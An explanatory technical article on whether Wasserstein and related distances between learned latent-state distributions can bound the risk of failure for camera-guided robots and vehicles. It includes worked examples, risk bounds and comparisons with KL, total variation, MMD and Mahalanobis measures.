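# Distances between learned state distributions as a safety measure under noisy observations

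## What does it mean to measure the distance between learned state distributions?

A distance between learned state distributions is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are, when both describe the internal state that a trained network computes from sensor data. Engineers use such numbers on robots and vehicles that act on camera images. If the internal state during a run moves far from every state recorded in earlier, safe runs, something may have gone wrong, and the distance might serve as a warning. The idea combines planning with incomplete information, which control theorists formulated in terms of probability in the 1960s, and optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, which Gaspard Monge began in 1781.

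### From a noisy image to a latent state

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter for a simulated car that has to steer round a circular obstacle. At each step the car received its heading and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which is some 49,000 numbers. Very few of those numbers matter individually, but together they show where the car is, which way it points and where the obstacle lies. An encoder, a network that maps observations to a compact internal description, replaces the image with a much shorter list called the latent state, which had 544 numbers in the paper's simulations.

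The encoder is one half of a world model, a learned model of how the latent state changes over time. The other half is a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. When the next image arrives, the encoder combines it with the prediction into a corrected latent state, which the transition model uses to make its next prediction. In many world models, each step produces a probability distribution, from which the program draws the latent state.

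Other designs give the encoder a history of observations. The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses a latent state computed over a sliding window of recent observations and never has access to the physical state. The window is useful because a single image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is rolling.

### The belief

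A single best guess at the state is often not enough. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that finds its way around a large office building from local readings at hallway intersections. Noise sometimes makes a corridor look like a corner, or a T-junction like an L-junction. The robot can also lack information that a sharper camera would not supply, because the north-east corner of the fourth floor may look exactly like the north-east corner of the seventh. A lost robot should perhaps go and read a sign, but a program that keeps only the most probable location cannot detect that the robot is lost.

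The standard formal model of this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a set of possible observations, and two tables of probabilities. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$. The robot never receives the state. What its program can keep is a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state given everything observed and done so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

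$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the belief predicted after the action, based on the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that would often produce this observation. The denominator rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

An exercise in *Class Meeting 03*, a page for a University of Chicago robotics course, gives a numerical example. A robot with a noisy camera faces a door that is equally likely to be open or closed. The camera returns "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. The robot does nothing and gets the reading "open". The weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for closed, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Next the robot pushes, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8. Prediction alone raises the probability of an open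 door to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, and a second "open" reading raises it to about 0.98. Most of the increase from 0.75 to 0.98 comes from the model of the robot's arm rather than from the camera. If that model is wrong, the belief can be both narrow and wrong.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail of the history would add anything about the present state. The exact update needs the correct $T$ and $O$ and a sum over every state. Nobody has these for a world seen through a camera, so learned systems approximate. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) first learn a latent model of the environment, using the true states only during training. They then train a second network to approximate the exact belief update in that latent model. This network outputs a latent distribution, which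 is a belief over states defined by the encoder.

Many systems use a simpler form, a Gaussian with one mean and one variance per latent coordinate. Avalos and colleagues count this as a limitation. For example, if the office robot is equally likely to be on the fourth or the seventh floor, a Gaussian with the right mean is centred halfway between the fifth and the sixth, where the robot very probably is not. Some designers avoid Gaussians for this reason. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the DreamerV2 world model instead uses discrete categories, which can represent a pedestrian who may turn either left or right.

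### One moment and many moments

"A distribution over latent states" can mean two different things. It can be a belief about a single moment, such as where a robot is now, and its spread then reflects uncertainty about the robot's one true position. It can also be a record of the robot's positions over many moments, which would be spread out even if every position were known exactly, because the robot moved.

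*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) defines both the belief $b_t$ at time $t$ and the empirical distribution of a whole run, which gives the share of time steps the robot spent in each state. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) likens the second kind of distribution to a bag of states, because it records what the robot visited but not the order.

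Confusing a robot's beliefs about its position with its actual positions can reward the wrong behavior. In an example from Zamboni and colleagues, a robot must search unknown terrain for a wounded person, so its training rewards it for spreading its positions widely. The true positions are hidden, so the algorithm samples positions from the robot's successive beliefs and measures their spread. A robot that stays put and remains uncertain about where it is produces samples scattered across the map, and earns the reward without covering any ground. Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem and counter it by penalizing uncertain beliefs.

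For Gaussian encoders the relation between the two objects is exact. Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, write $q(z \mid x_n)$ for the Gaussian that the encoder assigns to input $x_n$, and average over all $N$ inputs to get the aggregated posterior:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z \mid x_n)$$

The variance of this averaged distribution is the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose that, on one latent coordinate, each belief has a standard deviation of 0.14, while the means vary across many safe runs with a standard deviation of 0.48. The pooled variance is 0.14² + 0.48² = 0.25, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.5. Nearly all of the pooled variance comes from differences in where the robot went rather than from the encoder's uncertainty.

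### What safety work compares with what

The most common method compares the current latent distribution with a reference distribution recorded during operation known to be safe. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does this for robot dynamics. It estimates latent parameters that describe how the robot currently responds to commands, then measures how many standard deviations they are from their values on reference trajectories. A second score does the same for the world model's prediction errors, giving less weight to errors where the model had predicted high uncertainty. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) monitors a two-armed robot, and one of its scores is the similarity between the current latent state and the nearest one in a set of known safe data. Comparison with a reference needs no examples of failure, but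 without them it cannot distinguish dangerous states from those that are only unfamiliar.

When the comparison is with unsafe states, by contrast, a small distance is the bad sign. Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled images to mark out the region of latent space that corresponds to failure, for instance sweets spilled from an open bag that a robot arm is lifting. They then computed the larger set of latent states from which the robot ends in failure whatever it does. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user supply an image at run time to specify what to avoid. A related earlier paper, *Verification in the Loop* (2021), computes the set of states that a controller can reach and uses distances over that set, including a Wasserstein metric, to guide the controller's training.

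A third method is to train several transition models on the same data and measure how far their predictions diverge. The models should agree where data were plentiful, so their disagreement serves as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example of the errors that motivate such a check. When a planned motion led into a failure region, the world model's predicted images no longer resembled its training data and showed the robot jumping from there to a safe position.

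Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) reports that disagreement can stay low while the predictions are systematically wrong. Its method therefore compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one inferred after the next observation arrives. The observation provides information from outside the model, although the same encoder still processes it.

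### The Wasserstein distance

Several of these systems use other measures of difference. The Wasserstein distance builds on distances between single states, so it accounts for how far probability has to travel. Zhu and colleagues suggest picturing each distribution as a pile of sand. The work needed to reshape one pile into the other depends on how much sand has to move and how far.

A plan for moving the sand is a coupling: a joint distribution $\Gamma$ over pairs $(x,y)$ that states how much probability goes from $x$ to $y$. The amounts leaving each $x$ must add up to the first distribution $\mu$, and the amounts arriving at each $y$ to the second, $\nu$. A coupling may split a pile, sending half of what lies at $x$ to one destination and half to another. With $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ for the set of all couplings and $d$ for the ground metric, the distance between single states, the Wasserstein distance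 of order $p$ is

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left(\inf_{\Gamma \in \Pi(\mu,\nu)} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\Gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

For $p=1$ this is $W_1$, the smallest average distance that any plan moves the mass. For $p=2$ it is $W_2$, the square root of the smallest average squared distance. $W_2$ gives more weight to long moves and is never smaller than $W_1$.

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues is simple enough to calculate by hand. Four squares lie in a row. The third is a goal that the robot would recognise, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with equal probability on each of those three and tries to move east. Each attempt takes it east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise. If the robot doesn't see the goal after one move, its belief is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). If it still doesn't see the goal after a second, its belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The optimal plan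 for turning the first belief into the second moves 0.286 of the probability from the second square to the fourth, two squares away. So $W_1$ = 0.286 × 2 = 0.572 squares, and $W_2$ = √(0.286 × 4), or about 1.07 squares.

Those answers are in squares because the ground cost is measured in squares. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the ground cost is a modelling choice, since changing it changes both the best plan and what counts as similar. In a latent space, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers. The definition doesn't ensure that one unit of that distance corresponds to the same physical change everywhere, or to any change that matters.

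For Gaussians there is no need to search over couplings. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, plan robot motions so that the belief about the robot's final state ends up close to the goal in $W_2$, and use the closed form. For means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $P_1, P_2$ it is

$$W_2^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(P_1 + P_2 - 2\left(P_2^{1/2} P_1 P_2^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

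The first term is the squared distance between the centres. The second compares the size and shape of the two distributions. It vanishes when both distributions shrink to points, and $W_2$ then becomes the Euclidean distance between those points, as *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) notes. When the encoder gives each latent coordinate its own variance and no correlations between coordinates, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations.

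The formula uses only means and covariances. For non-Gaussian distributions, it gives a lower bound on the true $W_2$, and the bound can be useless. For example, an even split between floors four and seven has mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.5, so the formula gives a distance of zero between it and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, although the true distance is positive.

### A distance of 0.5

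On a single latent coordinate, let the reference distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the present one a Gaussian with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.9. Then

$$W_2 = \sqrt{(0.3-0)^2 + (0.9-0.5)^2} = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$$

The shift of the mean contributes 0.09 to the squared distance, and the wider spread contributes 0.16, or 64% of the total. If the distributions are beliefs, fog on the lens could cause the wider spread even when the robot is where it should be.

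Now suppose the hazard begins at 1.5 on this coordinate. Many other Gaussians lie at the same distance from the reference but put very different amounts of probability beyond 1.5.

| Distribution | $W_2$ from the reference | Probability beyond 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: mean 0, s.d. 0.5 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Mean 0.3, s.d. 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| Mean 0.5, s.d. 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
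| Mean −0.5, s.d. 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.003% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row describes complete certainty that the robot is in the middle of its usual range. It is the safest entry in the table but is as far from the reference as the most dangerous one.

Comparing a single moment with a reference pooled from many can also mislead. Suppose the reference pools the safe runs described earlier, in which each belief had a standard deviation of 0.14 and the means varied with a standard deviation of 0.48. The $W_2$ between one such belief and the pooled reference then has a root-mean-square value of √(0.48² + 0.36²) = 0.6, where 0.36 is the gap between the reference's standard deviation of 0.5 and the belief's 0.14. An ordinary safe moment thus typically lies farther from the reference than the 0.5 that looked like a warning. To account for this, an engineer has to either pool a window of recent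 moments before comparing or record how far individual safe beliefs usually lie from the reference.

A distance measures how much two distributions differ, and treating it as a measure of danger requires further argument about the encoder and about how risk varies across the latent space. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows two scenes that differ only in the position of a block, where the same push on a ball is safe in one scene and leads to failure in the other. An encoder that drops the block's position maps both scenes to the same latent state, so every distance between them is zero. If risk can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance, a small $W_1$ limits how much the expected risk can have risen since the reference was recorded, but a large $W_1$ does not show whether it has risen.

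## When does a small distance guarantee a small change in risk?

Let $Q$ be the reference distribution and $P$ the current one. If the Wasserstein distance between them is small, how much the risk under $P$ can exceed the risk under $Q$ depends on whether the risk concerns a cost that varies gradually from state to state, such as the force of a robot's grip, or an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a collision.

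In a simple example, the latent space is a line, the latent state was 0 throughout the safe runs, and the hazard begins at 4. In case A, 1% of the probability moves to 5, inside the hazard, and the rest stays at 0. In case B, all of the probability moves to 0.05. $W_1$ is 0.05 in both cases (0.01 × 5 in A and 1 × 0.05 in B), but the system fails 1% of the time in case A and never in case B.

### Costs that vary gradually

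Suppose a cost $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that moving from one latent state to another changes it by at most $L$ times the distance between them. A coupling $\Gamma$ pairs each state $x$ drawn from $P$ with a state $y$ drawn from $Q$. The difference between the two expected costs is therefore the average difference within the pairs:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right| = \left|\int \big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\,d\Gamma(x,y)\right| \le L\int d(x,y)\,d\Gamma(x,y)$$

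This inequality holds for every coupling, including the one that minimizes the integral on the right, and that minimum is $W_1$. So the expected cost changes by at most $L \times W_1$. If the cost is the position on the line, then $L=1$ and the expected cost rises by 0.05 in both cases, which equals the bound.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that no smaller limit would hold for every such cost:

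$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right)$$

The supremum runs over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By duality, the smallest average transport distance between the two distributions equals the largest difference in expected cost that any of these functions can produce. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved this for distributions on compact sets, and later proofs cover arbitrary distributions. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) uses the theorem to limit losses. For any distribution within distance $\rho$ of the estimated one, the expected reward is at most $L\rho$ below its estimate, where $L$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant.

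The constant can be large when costs accumulate over time. *SPiDR* (2025) compares a robot's total safety cost in a simulator with its total in reality, weighting later costs less through a discount factor $\gamma$. The gap is at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $W_1$ between the simulated and real next states. Here $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, the multiplier is 99, so a one-step distance of 0.05 allows a gap of almost 5. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) derives a similar result for planning in a learned latent space. If latent vectors have length at most $H$, the total cost of a $T$-step plan has a Lipschitz constant of $8HT$, which is 80 when $H = 1$ and $T = 10$.

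When the distributions are beliefs, the next observation can also move two nearby ones far apart. If case A is a belief, it gives 1% probability to state 5. After an observation that is 99 times as likely at 5 as at 0, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 50%. The reference belief stays at 0 because it gave 5 no probability, so $W_1$ jumps from 0.05 to 2.5. *Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) therefore does not assume that Bayesian updates bring beliefs closer together. It averages over the possible next observations and requires the resulting distributions over next beliefs to differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the present beliefs. If $\gamma\beta<1$, the best achievable long-run reward is Lipschitz in the $W_1$ distance between beliefs. This guarantee concerns averages, so a single revealing observation can still change the risk sharply.

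### Collisions and other yes-or-no events

The probability of a collision is the expected value of a function that equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. On the example line, this function jumps from 0 to 1 at 4, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the safe runs had kept the state at 3.999 instead of 0, moving every state by 0.001 would have raised the failure probability from 0 to 100%, with a $W_1$ of only 0.001. A limit on the failure probability therefore has to account for how much of the reference distribution lies close to the hazard.

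To obtain one, choose a margin $\delta$ and take the cheapest coupling of $P$ and $Q$. If the state $x$ drawn from $P$ is unsafe, then either its partner $y$ from $Q$ was within $\delta$ of the unsafe region or the two are more than $\delta$ apart. Markov's inequality limits how often the second can happen: a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $\delta$ with probability at most $m/\delta$. Here the quantity is the distance between the partners, whose mean is $W_1$. Hence

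$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le Q(\text{within } \delta \text{ of unsafe}) + \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\delta}$$

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) uses this argument with $\delta$ equal to the square root of $W_1$ to relate the Wasserstein distance to another metric. In the example, that would give a margin of 0.22 and a limit of 22% on the failure probability. But the reference has no probability between 0 and 4, so $\delta$ can be just under 4. The first term is then zero and the second is about 1.25%, which is close to the actual 1% in case A and far above the actual 0 in case B. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Caré and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the margin as a free parameter to tune for the best limit.

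No argument based on $W_1$ alone can give a bound below 1.25%. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives the exact worst case for a reference distribution made of recorded data points. In that case, the points nearest the hazard move first, each only as far as the boundary, until the permitted distance is used up. With all the data at 0 and a permitted $W_1$ of 0.05, 0.05/4 = 1.25% of the probability can reach the hazard.

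With more varied data the margin bound is slightly loose. Suppose that of 100 recorded points, 99 lie at 0 and one lies at 3. The permitted total movement is 100 × 0.05 = 5 units. Moving the point at 3 to the boundary takes 1 unit and moving one of the others takes the remaining 4, so the exact worst case is two points, or 2%. The margin bound is 2.25%, which is 1% for the point already within the margin plus the same 1.25% as before. Excluding that point would require a margin under 1, which would raise the bound above 5%.

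*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) tests the bound in a simulation. Pantazis and Chong used 1,000 trajectories of a simple two-dimensional system to compute regions meant to contain its future trajectories, with a margin for perturbations. They then drew 3,000 trajectories from slightly shifted and widened distributions, within a $W_1$ distance of 0.0243 of the originals. For all three region shapes they tried, fewer trajectories left the region than the bound allowed. However, the shift was mild, and they note that the term containing $W_1$ can become large for very different distributions unless the designer chooses another margin.

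When much of the reference distribution lies right beside the hazard, no useful margin exists. Another inequality can help if the quantity of interest is a single number and its distribution has no sharp peaks. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the fact that if one distribution's density never exceeds $M$, the probability of lying beyond any threshold differs between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt{2M\,W_1}$. This bound is weak, but it holds wherever the hazard begins. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 has a peak density of about 0.8, so a $W_1$ of 0.05 allows the probability to change by up to 28 percentage points.

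### Few long moves or many short ones

$W_1$ is the same in cases A and B, but $W_2$ differs because it gives more weight to long moves. It is √(0.01 × 5²) = 0.5 in case A and still 0.05 in case B. Applying Markov's inequality to the $p$-th power of the distance replaces the last term of the margin bound with $(W_p/\delta)^p$.

Letting $p$ grow without limit gives $W_\infty$, the longest distance that any probability has to move under the best plan. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the extra term disappears in this case. If nothing moves farther than $\beta$, the plan matches every unsafe state under $P$ to a state under $Q$ that is within $\beta$ of the unsafe region, so the failure probability is at most $Q(\text{within } \beta \text{ of unsafe})$. The table gives the limits for both cases, using a margin just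 under 4 for $W_1$ and $W_2$.

| Order | Distance, case A | Limit on failure, case A | Distance, case B | Limit on failure, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.05 | 1.25% | 0.05 | 1.25% |
| $W_2$ | 0.5 | 1.56% | 0.05 | 0.016% |
| $W_\infty$ | 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0 |

$W_\infty$ gives the exact answer for many short moves but no information for a few long ones, because it treats a 1% chance of moving 5 units the same as a certainty. $W_1$ gives the best limit in case A and the worst in case B. The choice of distance depends on the kind of fault an engineer expects. Slightly miscalibrated sensors shift every state a little, while an occasional corrupted image may move the latent state a long way.

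Comparing $W_2$ with $W_1$ is a better way to detect rare long moves than looking at $W_2$ alone, since moving everything by 0.5 also gives a $W_2$ of 0.5. The two distances are equal only if all the probability moves the same distance, as in case B. In case A, $W_2$ is ten times as large as $W_1$. The size of the space limits how far apart they can be. If no two states are more than $D$ apart, then $W_2^2 \le D\,W_1$, so on a line segment of length 5, a $W_1$ of 0.05 allows a $W_2$ of at most 0.5, which is the value in case A. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that on a bounded set, a sequence of distributions that converges in a Wasserstein distance of one finite order converges in all of them. However, a safety monitor compares which of two distributions is closer to the reference, and the result can still depend on the order.

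*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used recorded driving data to size a safety ball on road users driving straight ahead, aiming to cover 90% of cases, and then tested it on road users who were turning. The ball measured 20.3 metres and covered only 66.9% of the turning cases. Adding a margin for a shift of up to 8 metres in the $W_\infty$ sense raised coverage to 91.8% but enlarged the ball to 31.1 metres. A car that kept that much distance would be safer in turning traffic but unable to move on many streets.

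### Large distances that do no harm

Suppose all the probability in the example moves to −6, directly away from the hazard. Then $W_1$ is 6, or 120 times its value in case A, and failure is impossible. The margin bound is 6/4, or 150%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

The duality explains why, since it expresses $W_1$ as the largest change in expected cost over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, including one that increases toward −6. A small $W_1$ therefore guarantees a small change in expected cost for every such function, including those nobody has thought of. For the same reason, $W_1$ responds to movement in every direction. An engineer who knows where the hazard lies can instead track one relevant cost, such as the distance travelled toward it. That cost rises by 0.05 in case A and does not rise when everything moves to −6.

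Even when probability moves toward the hazard, the distance can be large while the risk rises only slightly. Gibbs and Su describe distributions in which a fraction $1/n$ of the probability moves a distance $n$. $W_1$ is 1 for every $n$, but at $n = 1000$ the probability of any event changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Yoon and Kim find the same asymmetry in decisions. A robot may be very uncertain about its state without needing to know more, if every possible state calls for nearly the same action. A confident belief may still need careful monitoring if a small change in it would change the right action. In some applications, however, people want to limit the distance itself. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, let a designer define a fleet of vehicles as safe when its distribution over a city stays close to a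 prescribed one. A regulator might require this so that every district has service.

### From latent space to the world

The inequalities hold in any space with a metric, so they hold in a latent space however badly the encoder has learned. To transfer them to real collisions, let $c$ be the true safety cost of a situation and $f$ the cost computed from its latent state. If the two differ on average by $e_Q$ in the reference data and by $e_P$ now, then

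$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P[c]-\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\right| \le L\,W_1(P,Q) + e_P + e_Q$$

Each term on the right corresponds to something an engineer has to establish.

The constant $L$ is small only if the safety cost is smooth in latent space, and learned safety costs often are not. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed, for instance, jumps at the boundary between them. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove a limit on how this steepness carries over to the safety value, which expresses how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Let $L_f$ be the most that one time step can multiply the distance between two states. If $\gamma L_f<1$, the Lipschitz constant of the safety value is at most that of the classifier's output times

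$$\max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.1$, the factor is 10. In a simulated car, a safety value built on a classifier rated all the sampled actions about equally safe, while one built on a smooth cost rated roughly half of them less safe. The paper's remedy is to penalize steep gradients during training.

$L$ also depends on the units of the latent space. An encoder that multiplies every latent coordinate by ten makes $W_1$ ten times as large and $L$ ten times as small, while the risk stays the same. A distance of 0.05 can therefore be judged small or large only after measuring $L$ for the same encoder. For a simulated racing car, Cherenson and colleagues used a constant of 2.0 for all states, based on 100 recorded laps. Such an estimate can be too low, because the recordings may not include the states where the slope is greatest.

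The error terms $e_Q$ and $e_P$ measure whether the encoder has kept the information that determines safety. An engineer can estimate $e_Q$ by checking the predicted cost against labelled reference data, but cannot do the same for $e_P$ in advance, because $e_P$ concerns the present conditions, which may be unfamiliar. $e_P$ can also be large while $W_1$ is zero, as with the encoder that drops the block's position.

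A guarantee also needs an upper limit on the distance itself. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate $W_1$ through its dual form, as Zhu and colleagues describe, by training a neural network to act as the separating function. A network can represent only some of the functions in the supremum, so if it respects the Lipschitz limit, its estimate may be too low but is never too high. A transport plan is better for safety because any valid coupling, even a poor one, gives a transport cost at or above the true $W_1$.

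Both methods work on samples, however, and samples can miss a rare but dangerous change. In case A, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 independent samples from the present distribution contain no state at 5, and the estimated distance is then exactly zero at every order. It takes about 300 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Successive camera images are far from independent, so a robot's monitor would need more than 300 images to have the same chance of detecting the change.

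## How does the Wasserstein distance compare with other divergences?

Many systems that compare latent distributions use a measure other than the Wasserstein distance, usually because the alternative needs less computation or is easier to train with. As before, $Q$ is the reference distribution and $P$ is the current one.

### Five other measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probability densities $p$ and $q$ state by state:

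$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

Its unit is the nat. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) describes it as the surprise of an observer who expects data from $Q$ and receives data from $P$. For two Gaussians on a line, *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives the closed form, which in the present notation is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2+(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}-\frac12$$

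In the earlier example, the reference distribution $Q$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the present distribution $P$ has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.71 nats from $P$ to $Q$ but only 0.30 nats from $Q$ to $P$, because the wide distribution often produces states that are very improbable under the narrow one, while the reverse seldom happens. A monitor would normally compute the divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which is sensitive to states that were rare in the safe runs.

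The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

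All three ignore how far apart states are. In case A, where 1% of the probability moved from 0 to 5, total variation is 0.01, and it would be the same if that 1% had moved only to 0.001. In case B, where everything moved by 0.05, total variation is 1, its maximum. $W_2$ is 0.5 in case A and 0.05 in case B, which reverses the ranking. Total variation is a $W_1$ distance with a ground metric in which any two different states are exactly 1 apart.

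Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does use distances, through a kernel $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two states are. Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *KerJEPA*, define it as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. The formula takes the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts the similarity between them. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, which falls from 1 to almost 0 within a few multiples of the bandwidth $h$. Beyond that range MMD ignores distance. With $h=1$ it is 0.014 in case A, and it would stay at 0.014 if the 1% had moved to 50 instead of 5. In case B it is 0.050. With $h=10$ the values are 0.0048 and 0.0050, because so wide a kernel compares little more than the means, which are equal in the two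 cases.

The Mahalanobis distance scores a single latent state $z$ against the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the reference:

$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

On one coordinate, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) applies the squared form to latent states, after adding a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ so that the matrix has a stable inverse. The distance uses only the mean and covariance of the reference distribution. If the office robot's safe runs were split evenly between the fourth and seventh floors, either floor would score 1, while a point halfway between the fifth and sixth, where the robot has never been, would score 0.

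The five Gaussians in the earlier table all lie at a $W_2$ of 0.5 from the reference, but their values on the other measures differ. The Mahalanobis column shows the squared distance averaged over the present distribution, so its value for the reference itself is 1.

| Present distribution | KL from $P$ to $Q$ | Total variation | Mean squared Mahalanobis | Probability beyond 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
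| Mean 0.3, s.d. 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 3.6 | 9.1% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 6.7% |
| Mean 0.5, s.d. 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Mean −0.5, s.d. 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.003% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Mahalanobis distance follows the risk best here, because the hazard lies outside the usual range and the score grows in every outward direction. It would do badly if the hazard lay between two clusters of safe states. KL and total variation are both highest for the safest row. No measure in the table distinguishes the shift toward the hazard from the shift away from it.

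### Distributions that do not overlap

Suppose a learned model predicts that a robot's next state lies in one interval, and the robot actually reaches states in another interval of the same length. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works through this case. If the intervals do not overlap, KL is infinite, because the ratio $p/q$ has a zero in the denominator, total variation is 1, and JS is $\ln 2$. These values are the same whether the gap is a millimetre or a kilometre. The Wasserstein distance equals the distance between the midpoints, so it falls as the prediction improves.

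This matters most in training, where a program improves a network by following the slope of a loss. Zhu and colleagues describe the problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Early in training, when the agent most needs a gradient, it mostly visits states that the expert never visited. A classifier that estimates JS by telling the agent's states from the expert's then saturates and provides almost no gradient.

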